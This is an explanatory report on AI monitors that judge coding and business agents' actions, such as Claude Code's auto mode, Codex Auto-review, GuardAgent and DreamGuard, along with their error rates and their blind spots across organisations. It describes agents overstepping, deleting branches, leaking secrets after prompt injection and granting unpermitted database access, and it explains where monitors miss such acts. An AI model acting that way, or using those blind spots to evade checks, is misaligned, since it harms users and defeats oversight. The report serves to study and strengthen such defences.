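# Runtime monitoring of AI agents by other AI agents, and its limits between organisations

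## What is a monitor agent, and where does one organisation's reach end?

Runtime monitoring of AI agents means using one AI system to watch another while it works, and to report or stop actions that look unsafe. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and observes the result. Companies use such agents to write code, process insurance claims, answer customers and, in a few places, negotiate purchases. A company can watch its own agent closely, but it can see far less of an agent that belongs to the firm on the other side of a deal.

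*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, illustrates the difficulty with a company whose agent shops for servers in an online marketplace where each supplier has its own selling agent. The company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000. Partway through a few days of negotiation, someone at the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the permissions system. But the buying agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because the seller is a separate company, the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

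Suppose each company in the example had an AI system monitoring its own agent. The buyer's monitor might catch the mistake if someone had connected it to the permissions system. The supplier's monitor would see what looked like a normal order, because the corrected limit is in the buyer's records. Both monitors could therefore work properly and still let the deal through.

The case goes slightly beyond current practice. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers still use human negotiators, as Reid and colleagues point out.

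### What a monitor agent does

A tool call is a request by an agent to do something outside itself, such as run a command, send a message or make a payment. The trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's instructions, tool calls and results up to a given moment. For the server purchase, it would contain the original instruction, the single permission check, several days of offers and counter-offers, and the call that commits the company to pay.

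A monitor agent is an AI system that judges another agent's behaviour after deployment and can report problems, issue warnings, block actions or stop the agent. It typically reads some or all of the agent's trajectory and judges the latest step.

Three more familiar safeguards resemble a monitor agent. Safety training happens before deployment and changes what the model is disposed to do, whereas a monitor judges the model's conduct without changing the model. A message filter checks one input or output at a time for something like a customer's card number. It would let the final server order through, since the order is wrong only in light of a permission that changed days earlier. A plain log records the trajectory but doesn't evaluate it, so it helps only if someone reads it.

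Real products mix several kinds of check. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes safeagents, a tool that sits between an agent and its model and checks each tool call before the agent's software runs it. It can use fixed rules, pattern detectors, or a second model as judge. It is a monitor agent in the sense used here only when it uses the second model.

Once a monitor has reached a verdict on an action, its mildest response is to record the action for later review. It can also warn the agent or a person and let the action go ahead. It can block the one tool call, which leaves the agent running and free to try another route. It can hold the action until a human approves it, or stop the agent altogether. Recording can wait until after the action, but blocking and holding work only if the verdict arrives before the action takes effect, so they slow the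 agent down. Reid and colleagues warn that when an agent is stopped, any agents it launched to do parts of its task can carry on unseen unless the shutdown signal passes down to them.

### Two ways to be wrong

A monitor can let a dangerous action through or raise the alarm over a harmless one. The invented figures below cover 100 tool calls, 10 of them dangerous.

| | Monitor blocks or flags | Monitor lets through | Total |
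|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless action | 9 | 81 | 90 |

The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor lets through, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. Statisticians call these the false-negative and false-positive rates. The two rates have different denominators, which a single "accuracy" figure hides. The monitor above is right 89 times in 100, but one that never flagged anything would be right 90 times in 100 while missing every dangerous action.

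Estimating workload from the two rates also requires knowing how common dangerous calls are. If only 10 tool calls in 10,000 are dangerous, the same monitor still catches 8 of them. But it now flags 999 of the 9,990 harmless calls too, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. Somebody has to deal with those alarms or decide to ignore them.

### Why companies turned to AI monitors

Having people check what agents do is an alternative that works at low volume, but agents act faster than people can read, and the volume grows with every agent a company adds. Reid and colleagues call the result oversight saturation. Reviewers start to trust the automated output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated approval requests wear them down until they approve by reflex, and in time they may lose the skill to judge the work at all. This decline can go unnoticed for a long time before a failure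 gets through. Their report recommends capping each reviewer's load, planting known-bad outputs in the queue to test whether reviewers notice, and leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy.

The research firm Gartner cites the same shortage of human attention to argue for "guardian agents", the label that many vendors now use. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, an undated page for business readers, defines them as AI designed to monitor other AI. It expects them to mature in three phases, first checking the quality of outputs, then observing and explaining how a system works, and finally detecting and shutting down rogue AI. Gartner also applies the label more loosely, to a bank's tool for finding customers a suitable loan and a tool that tells parents whether a newly licensed teenager has arrived safely, neither of which is a monitor agent as this report uses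 the term.

Microsoft adopted the name in October 2026. On 19 October, Abdo (2026) announced the company's new controls on its security blog in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*. The "insider" comparison treats an agent like an employee with access to important systems. Microsoft's *Plan your Ignite agenda* (2026) explains that agents can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control at machine speed.

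In *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, Riley (2026) reports that Microsoft's software first looks for agents on employees' machines, where it now recognises 60 types. The company is extending its identity system to cover them. Each agent has a risk score, which rises when its behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. As the score rises, the system may restrict the agent to read-only access or require a person to approve higher-impact actions. At the highest scores, it isolates or stops the agent. A change in the score also prompts a team of Guardian Agents to investigate. These can recommend containment or apply it on their own, while people keep control of the policy and approval rules.

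In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), agrees that companies should use models to test and verify each other. But he argues that a company that relies only on this may end up with "nested black boxes", with one opaque model monitoring another inside an opaque system. He concludes that the controls over what a model can access and do must sit outside the model, and that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut it down mid-task.

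The risk score draws on signals from the customer's own systems, namely Microsoft's identity, endpoint, cloud and network tools. A supplier's agent running on the supplier's servers would ordinarily leave no such signals, and the customer could revoke only the access it had granted. Products of this kind are own-side monitors, meaning that the organisation that runs the watched agent also chooses, configures and runs the monitor.

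### Where a control can sit

Hyland-Wood and colleagues distinguish three places for a control: in the model, through training; around one agent, through prompts, monitors, restricted environments and permissions; and at the interaction point, where one agent's action takes effect on another party.

The server purchase could have gone differently at any of these points. Training might have produced a model that rechecks its authority before it spends money. A monitor or a permissions check on the buyer's side might have caught the outdated limit. The marketplace could have refused to complete any order until both sides had confirmed the terms, or imposed a cooling-off period, which Reid and colleagues suggest for this sort of case.

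Training and monitoring, however good, belong to whoever runs the agent. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that safeagents protects an owner from the owner's own agent, but the owner can switch safeagents off, and the other parties get no record they can check. They have an interest in this argument because they designed a system for enforcing rules at the interaction point, but the point about ownership holds whether or not their system is any good. A supplier told by a buyer that "our agent is monitored" learns something about the buyer's intentions but gains no power over the buyer's agent.

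Architecture-level governance means that the systems through which agents act enforce rules, whatever the agents or their monitors conclude. For example, a payment system might reject every payment above the current limit, regardless of the agent's reason. This is a fixed rule, meaning that software can always decide it from recorded facts, here the amount and the limit, without a model's judgement. The approach rests on an old idea in computer security, which Nadella dates to the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or alter whatever enforces its permissions.

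Architecture, meaning fixed rules, and monitor agents can each be applied either to a single agent or at the point where agents interact. A company can put fixed rules around its own agent, as Microsoft's package does. According to Riley, company-wide limits stop an agent from ever holding more authority than the person it works for. A marketplace could also run a monitor agent over everything its participants' agents do. The location of a control determines whom it binds, while the mistakes it can make depend on how it decides. A fixed rule never misjudges an amount, but it can't detect whether a message misleads the agent that reads it.

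### Three tiers of common rules

How much a company can monitor depends on what it shares with the other organisation. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation sets the permissions of every agent in the system, owns the logs and can stop any of the agents. An internal IT help desk whose agents sort tickets and reset passwords is an example. An agent that runs on an outside vendor's model also counts, because the report treats the company and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

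Under federated governance, several organisations let their agents interact under agreed rules, but each governs only its own agents. The report compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because both countries work within a shared international framework. For agents, the framework has a contractual part, which covers matters such as liability and disputes, and a technical part, which can include common message formats, shared identity systems and monitoring across all the participants. The participants may write the rules together, or a marketplace may impose them. The server purchase falls in this tier, so the buyer had a dispute process to use.

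Open environments have no common authority, and nobody vouches for the agent on the other side. A company may not know whom that agent acts for, or even whether it is an agent. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty in these environments as possibly hostile. A company can restrict its own agent to a narrow set of actions, or join others in adopting voluntary standards for identity and trust.

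An organisational boundary runs between agents in the federated and open tiers. It is the line past which an organisation cannot inspect, configure or stop an agent on its own authority. Reid and colleagues use "organisation" for any unit with its own governing authority, so two divisions of one firm can have a boundary between them if neither can halt the other's agents. A later section covers what a monitor loses at this boundary.

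For now, most deployments stay well within one organisation's control. When the Gradient Institute consulted companies in mid-2026, it found mostly agents that help staff with internal work and tightly restricted agents that deal with customers. Systems of agents deliberately connected to one another were rare. The institute's report treats moving to a higher tier as a company's own decision about where to deploy, but it also describes how a company can get there by accident. A firm builds a service agent for human customers and governs it as a purely internal system. If a customer then uses an AI assistant to talk to it, the firm's agent is dealing with an agent that the firm does not control.

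## How does a monitor agent judge another agent's action?

An organisation that runs both an agent and its monitor can let the monitor read the agent's whole trajectory. The monitor still has to turn that record into a decision about the next step. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, writes the task as a function that fits most monitors:

(history, proposed action) → (verdict, risk level, confidence, explanation)

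The history is the trajectory so far. The proposed action is a tool call that the agent has requested but its software hasn't yet run, along with details such as the tool's name and the exact command. Yang allows four verdicts. "Allow" and "warn" let the action run, "block" stops it, and "review" sends it to a person or to a second set of rules. Many monitors give a simpler verdict, sometimes only a yes or no.

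AgentTrust, Yang's own monitor, starts with checks that need little computation. It rewrites disguised commands in plain form, such as a delete command stored under another name, and compares the result with 170 rules. A language model judges only the cases that the rules leave unclear. If that model is unreachable, AgentTrust returns "review" instead of allowing the action.

### One command through Claude Code's auto mode

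Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, decides whether to approve each action instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in this mode from August. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

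Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve in order to finish the task. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. An attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice. Anthropic tuned the classifier to the first two. Overeager behaviour is hard to spot because the agent is trying to help, so its reasoning contains nothing hostile.

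In one example from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, stored on the user's machine, on a shared server or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to select some of them and issued a command to delete the ones it had selected.

Under auto mode, Claude Code would first check whether the command can skip review. A built-in allowlist exempts tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text. Users can add their own exemptions, but auto mode suspends any broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Edits to files inside the project also skip review, because the user can inspect them later through version control. Neither the built-in allowlist nor the exemption for project edits covers a command that deletes branches on a server,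 so this command goes to the classifier.

The classifier first runs a fast filter that outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags the command, the same model processes the same input again, with an instruction to reason carefully. It compares the action with more than twenty block rules, which cover actions such as irreversible deletion, disabling logs and sending data to outside services. It then checks whether an exception permits the action and, finally, whether the user authorised it.

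That last test is strict, since anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. Auto mode would block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only the branches on their own machine.

Most actions clear the fast filter, so Anthropic uses careful reasoning only on those that show some sign of danger. This second check cuts the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

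After a block, the session continues. In place of the command's result, the agent receives the denial and the reason for it, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. It could, for example, ask the user which branches to delete. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry, but a misbehaving agent also gets more chances. To limit these, auto mode hands over to a human after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session. If Claude Code is running without a user present, auto mode shuts the process down instead.

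The verdict depends on the model and a written policy, and Anthropic has changed both. The classifier first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and when Anthropic's servers do the review, Claude Code denies any action for which they return no verdict. The original rules blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch. The current defaults in Anthropic's configuration guide allow this, but still block pushes that overwrite the branch's history or contain secrets.

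Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic explains that the classifier can no longer approve sending code or secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for it. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable feature called Auto-review, which uses a different test to decide which actions need judging. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits what it can change or reach. When it needs to go beyond those limits, it sends a request to a separate reviewer agent, which returns a decision and a reason. According to OpenAI's account of its own use of Codex, the reviewer receives the planned action and recent context, and can approve even a high-risk action if the user has given enough authorisation. This leaves the reviewer with fewer actions to judge, but actions inside the sandbox run without review.

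Codex uses a separate reviewer whose only job is to decide whether an action should run. OpenAI argues against having the working agent check itself, because an agent optimised to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle.

### What the monitor gets to read

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier's input.

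Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a file belonged to it, and the classifier could accept the claim. Removing tool results protects against prompt injection, because hostile instructions usually arrive in a file or web page that a tool has fetched.

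Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent follows it. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still detect that the agent is sending passwords to an outside address and that the user never asked for this.

The drawback is that the classifier can't always identify where a detail came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a legitimate search or made it up.

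Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs on a set of overeager actions from real sessions. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The set contained 52 actions, all by Anthropic's own agent, so the result supports this product's design but is weak evidence about monitors in general.

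Later versions restored some context. According to Anthropic, the classifier now receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. Software can look up both facts directly, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of them.

The agent still reads everything its tools return, so a separate probe scans those results first. If the probe finds something that looks like an injected instruction, it adds a warning before the agent sees the text. To succeed, an attack would have to get past the probe, mislead the agent and produce a tool call that a classifier would accept without having seen the malicious text.

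Other monitors read the agent's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Chain-of-thought monitoring searches that text for signs of a harmful plan. It can catch an agent whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals a bad intention. It fails if the agent acts on reasoning it doesn't write down, but a monitor that judges actions can still catch the harmful step. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary for this reason. Reading the reasoning also requires more access, because someone has to record it and pass it to the monitor.

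### Before the action, before the reply or after the session

Auto mode and Auto-review judge an action before it happens. To limit the delay, both products exempt large classes of action from review.

AgentDoG 1.5, a family of small monitoring models from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, checks an agent's work after the agent has drafted its final reply. *AgentDoG 1.5* (Hu, Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records the agent's tool calls, their results and, where available, the agent's reasoning. The software holds the draft while a monitoring model reads the whole record and writes a short analysis, then a verdict. The software sends the reply to the user if the verdict is "safe" and blocks it otherwise.

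Long tasks can involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls, and checking each one would slow the agent noticeably. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the version with 4 billion parameters wrote roughly 380 to 490 tokens per verdict at about 0.02 seconds per token, or about 8 to 10 seconds per verdict. Checking 50 tool calls this way would add at least six minutes. Agent frameworks also differ in where they let outside software intervene, but the common ones all allow it just before the reply.

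This arrangement can stop an agent from revealing a secret in its answer, but it can't recover a file that the agent deleted earlier. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and tested only cases where blocking the reply could still prevent the harm. They kept 35 cases from one collection of attacks on personal agents, because many of the others did their damage before the reply. They recommend adding permission rules, checks on selected tool calls, and human approval for high-risk actions.

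A monitor can also review a session after it ends. Anthropic did this for Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, would score 7. A second score recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which separates an agent's overreach from a user's risky instruction. This kind of review can't prevent harm in the session it examines, but it shows the organisation what its live checks miss, without delaying the agent.

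### Single steps and whole trajectories

Some harm is visible only across several steps. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they publish a confidential document.

The simplest remedy is to list dangerous sequences of commands in advance. AgentTrust checks for seven, including one in which an agent reads a file of secrets, encodes it and sends it to an outside address. When a sequence matches, AgentTrust raises the risk level even if each command looks harmless on its own. The check misses any sequence that isn't on the list.

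A language model that rereads the full history before each action could spot unlisted sequences of actions, but the history keeps growing. Yang notes that a typical Claude Code session can reach 100,000 tokens or more. AgentTrust reduces this rereading by storing earlier judgements and re-examining only what has changed.

DreamGuard keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the trajectory and updates it after every step, so it does not need to reread the trajectory. When the agent proposes an action, a small neural network predicts how the action would change the summary. It then calculates two scores from the prediction, one estimating whether the action itself would cause harm and the other whether the trajectory is heading towards harm.

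Lin and colleagues trained the second score on trajectories in which they knew the first harmful step. A step that comes d steps before the harm gets a target value of

exp(−(d − 1)/ρ)

where ρ controls how quickly the value fades. If ρ were 2, the targets for one, two and three steps before the harm would be 1, 0.61 and 0.37. Beyond a chosen distance the target is zero. The network therefore learns to raise its estimate gradually as trouble approaches.

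Early warning signs are weak, so DreamGuard averages the second score over time before combining it with the first. It blocks the action if the first score passes a threshold, holds it if only the combined score passes its own threshold, and otherwise lets it through. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using safe trajectories to limit false alarms.

DreamGuard takes 25 milliseconds per check on average, so 50 checks would add about 1.25 seconds. But it produces scores without written reasons, so a person who has to resolve a held action must work out what the problem is.

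### When an agent delegates part of its task

Agents often launch other agents, called subagents, to do parts of a task. A subagent takes its instructions from the agent that launched it, so those instructions appear in its record where the user's messages would normally be. If the first agent has already gone beyond what the user wanted, the subagent's actions will look authorised to a monitor that judges them against the user's wishes.

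Auto mode therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's request. Auto mode can then refuse the delegation. If the delegation goes ahead, the subagent's actions go through the same review as any others.

When the subagent finishes, the classifier runs a second check on everything it did, because the subagent may have read something malicious while working. Anthropic explains that if the classifier finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results but still passes them on. The agent that receives them keeps the subagent's useful work, but its safety then depends on taking the warning seriously. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier now also reviews each message Claude sends to another agent before it is delivered.

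These checks work because Claude Code launches the subagents and can route their actions to the classifier. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, point out that a control can judge only the actions that pass through it. They conclude that a control covers a subagent only if the subagent sends its tool calls through the same software or inherits the same controls. They reached this conclusion by analysing the designs, and their experiments tested other kinds of action.

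They also describe a trade-off in where to put the control. A checkpoint between an agent and its tool servers sees the full content of each request, but misses anything the agent does by another route. A monitor in the core of the operating system sees nearly every action, but not the content.

### Turning written policies into checks

Auto mode gives a model its policy as text, and the model judges the action. In an earlier approach, a model writes a program that makes the decision. In *GuardAgent* (June 2024), Xiang, Zheng and colleagues presented what they describe as the first agent built to guard other agents. Its user supplies the safety requirements, a description of the monitored agent, that agent's input, and a log of its reasoning and actions. A language model turns these into a plan and then into code, drawing on similar past cases. GuardAgent runs the code, which approves or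 denies the action.

One test of GuardAgent shows why code can help. A nurse asks a hospital's agent a question that requires both the medication and diagnosis databases, but nurses may not read the diagnosis database. A language model that judged the request in ordinary prose added the diagnosis database to the nurse's permissions on its own and granted access. GuardAgent's code compared the databases the question needed with those the nurse was allowed to use, and denied access.

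The code gives the same answer every time it runs, but the model still has to connect the request to the right rule. With GPT-4 as its model, GuardAgent did worse on a broad rule that limited searches for films, music and videos to users in certain countries, because the details of the requests obscured how they related to the rule.

Xiang and colleagues also tried writing the access rules into the hospital agent's instructions, with no separate monitor. They had chosen questions that the agent could answer correctly without the rules. With the rules added, the agent correctly answered only 3.2% of the permitted requests when running on GPT-4, and 28% to 60% when running on three Llama models. GuardAgent left all the permitted answers intact. Newer models might handle the extra instructions better, but the experiment supports OpenAI's case for having one agent do the task and another enforce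 the rules.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, March 2025) starts from long policy documents such as a company handbook or the EU's AI Act. It uses a language model to extract the rules and break them into simple statements that are either true or false. It then groups the rules by the type of action they govern, so that a purchase triggers only the rules about purchases.

When the watched agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent has to establish the relevant facts. It can search the earlier trajectory, put yes-or-no questions to a model or call a content-moderation service. It then runs code to check each rule. Some of the extracted rules may be inaccurate, and treating every rule as absolute would cause many false alarms, so each rule has a learned weight. ShieldAgent uses the weights to compare the situation in which the agent acts with the one in which it doesn't. The probability it assigns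 to each is

P = exp(sum of the weights of the rules obeyed) / Z

where Z scales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the only rule forbids purchases without the user's confirmation and has a weight of 2. If the user hasn't confirmed, buying breaks the rule and scores exp(0) = 1, while not buying obeys it and scores exp(2) ≈ 7.4. Dividing each score by their sum gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. ShieldAgent permits an action only if its probability minus the probability of not acting reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of −0.1, ShieldAgent blocks the purchase because the difference is −0.76. If the user had confirmed, both options would obey the rule, the difference would be zero and ShieldAgent would permit the purchase.

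ShieldAgent returns its verdict with a list of the broken rules and an explanation, so a person can trace the decision back to the policy. A language model wrote these rules, unlike the fixed rules in the previous section, and models also supply some of the facts. Either step can introduce a mistake.

### Reading a model's internal states

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer before it produces a word. A probe is a small classifier that reads these internal numbers directly.

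Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, found that a monitoring model's internal states can hold information that its answer leaves out. They compared pairs of trajectories with identical messages and actions but different descriptions of the tool, so that the same call was safe in one and unsafe in the other. Three existing monitoring models did no better than chance at telling the safe trajectory from the unsafe one, but a simple measurement of the same models' internal states ranked most pairs correctly. When Jiao and Anderson instead changed the description of a tool that the agent never used, the signal nearly disappeared, which suggests that the measurement responded to the unsafe call and not just to the edit.

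The monitor TACIT feeds a complete trajectory through an open model once and takes the internal state x from one layer. The simplest version calculates the probability that the trajectory is unsafe as σ(u·x + c), where u and c are learned during training and σ converts u·x + c to a number between 0 and 1. TACIT doesn't generate any text, so it is fast but gives the user no explanation.

TACIT reads the internal states of its own model as that model processes the trajectory, so it doesn't need access to the watched agent's model. A probe could instead read the internal states of the watched agent's model as the agent works, but a company that rents the model from a vendor normally lacks the access this requires.

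All these monitors depend on whoever runs the agent to supply the trajectory. Those that block actions or replies also need the agent's software to wait for a verdict.

| Monitor | When it judges | What it needs from the watched agent |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Before each action that isn't exempt | User's messages, tool calls and some facts about the repository |
| Auto-review | Before an action crosses the sandbox limit | Planned action and recent context |
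| GuardAgent | Before an output or action goes through | Description of the agent, its inputs, and logs of its reasoning and actions |
| ShieldAgent | Before each action | Earlier observations and actions, the current observation and the proposed action |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | Before the final reply | Tool calls, results, draft reply and, where available, reasoning |
| DreamGuard | Before each action | Task instruction, observations and actions |
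| TACIT | Once a trajectory is complete | Full trajectory, including system instructions and tool descriptions |
| Probe on the agent's own model | While the model works | The model's internal states |

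## How often do monitor agents catch failures?

Some of the most detailed public figures on a monitor in everyday use are for auto mode, the classifier that approves or blocks the actions of Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic published the first set in March 2026, when the feature was new. Anthropic had to test separately how often the classifier blocked harmless actions and how often it approved dangerous ones, because dangerous actions are very rare in ordinary work.

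To measure false alarms, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 tool calls that agents had made while working for its employees. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. To measure misses, the company collected 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted, which an employee had refused at the time or a later review had flagged. Auto mode let through 17% of these, or about 9. Anthropic also generated 1,000 attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders, many of them disguised, and auto mode missed 5.7%.

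| Actions tested | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Filter plus careful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most realistic of the miss rates but also the least reliable. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any case where an agent overreached and neither the employee nor a later review noticed. The generated leaks are far more numerous, but they reflect their designers' ideas of how data might escape.

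### Misread consent

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the deletion or change to shared infrastructure as dangerous, but had wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

For example, a user tells the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent decides to overwrite the branch's history on the server, which the user never mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier treated that one approval as standing permission. Anthropic calls such hints "approval-shaped evidence". The classifier finds them but doesn't check whether they cover everything the action would affect.

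Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits. Its earlier test of a classifier that read only tool calls had shown the same trade-off. A monitor that requires explicit permission for every detail would be safer, but it would bring back the constant questions that auto mode was meant to remove.

OpenAI's Auto-review, which judges requests to leave the Codex sandbox, also seems to be worse at catching actions the user hasn't authorised than at catching attacks. In synthetic tests reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), it missed 9.7% of the overeager actions but only 0.7% of the prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The gap disappears when injections that tried to delete or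 tamper with data are included, because Auto-review then missed 9.8% of the injections. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of these extra misses were actions too minor to block, and that researchers often agreed.

OpenAI wrote its overeager cases, while Anthropic took its own from real sessions. Neither company tested its monitor on the other's cases, so the 9.7% doesn't show that Auto-review judges consent better than auto mode.

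### Why a correct block can be the exception

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and auto mode performs as it did in March:

- It stops 10 × 0.83 = 8.3 dangerous actions and lets 1.7 pass.
- It blocks 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40 harmless actions.

Of about 48 blocks, only 8 are correct, or roughly one in six. In general, if b is the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

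share of blocks that are correct = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The result depends heavily on b. About two blocks in three would be correct if 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, but only about one in 49 if a single action were. Anthropic hasn't published b for ordinary use, so nobody outside the company can say what share of auto mode's real blocks are justified.

Anthropic accepts a second check that raises the miss rate because it greatly reduces false alarms. By the same arithmetic, the fast filter alone would stop 9.3 of the 10 dangerous actions, one more than the full system, but it would also block 849 harmless ones instead of 40. Those 40 are tolerable because the agent usually only has to retry once after a false alarm in auto mode. If a person had to review every block, they would see 40 false alarms alongside 8 useful ones, and might start approving actions without checking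 them.

The number of actions a monitor blocks is weak evidence of how well it works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto include at least one denial, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is working. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 25 harmless actions would have a 1 − 0.996²⁵ ≈ 9.5% chance of at least one denial. Gusto's figure could come from dangerous actions caught, false alarms or any mixture of the two.

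OpenAI's numbers have a similar gap. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't look.
- Auto-review judged the other 720 and approved 713.
- It denied 7. Codex found a safer route after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

A user approving by hand would have faced 720 interruptions instead of 3. However, nearly all of the 7 denials might be false alarms. In a separate test, Auto-review rejected 0.9% of requests that users had approved, and 0.9% of 720 is between 6 and 7. This comparison assumes that users were right to approve those requests.

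### How the human alternative performs

In its March article, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. In August, it published a study of how carefully people review such actions.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a purpose-built environment. They knew it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%).

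Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Having testers also check everything auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. Both would have let 110 commands run.

The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This supports Reid and colleagues' account of oversight saturation.

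The comparison of misses is fair because the testers and auto mode faced identical commands. How well the 13.6% applies to people working on their own computers is less clear. The testers may have been careless because none of their own files were at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for either side in this study, which matters because a monitor could have scored 100% by blocking every command.

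Real use suggests that the testers weren't unusual. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of whole plans the agent presents for approval. People seem more willing to use their judgement when the question is worth their time, so the study is much stronger evidence against asking them about every command than against asking them about a few important decisions.

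Given the testers' record, Auto-review's false-alarm rate may also be overstated. If users approve most dangerous requests they see, some of the approved requests that Auto-review rejected may have deserved rejection.

Anthropic's second comparison used its review of flagged Claude Code sessions from real work. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained harm that scored 7 or more for severity and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic examined.

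These figures come from actual consequences, which the planted commands couldn't provide. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different tasks. The percentages also cover only sessions already flagged as suspicious, so they don't show how common serious harm is across all sessions. The comparison would also be distorted if the safety systems were more likely to flag one kind of session than the other.

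OpenAI has similar but looser evidence. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Sottiaux said this happened most often when Codex had full access to the machine and both the sandbox and Auto-review were off. We can't tell how much protection the two provide without knowing how many people use Codex that way.

Anthropic designed these comparisons, sells the product and decided what to publish. Despite the headline figures, it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

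### Attacks designed to get through

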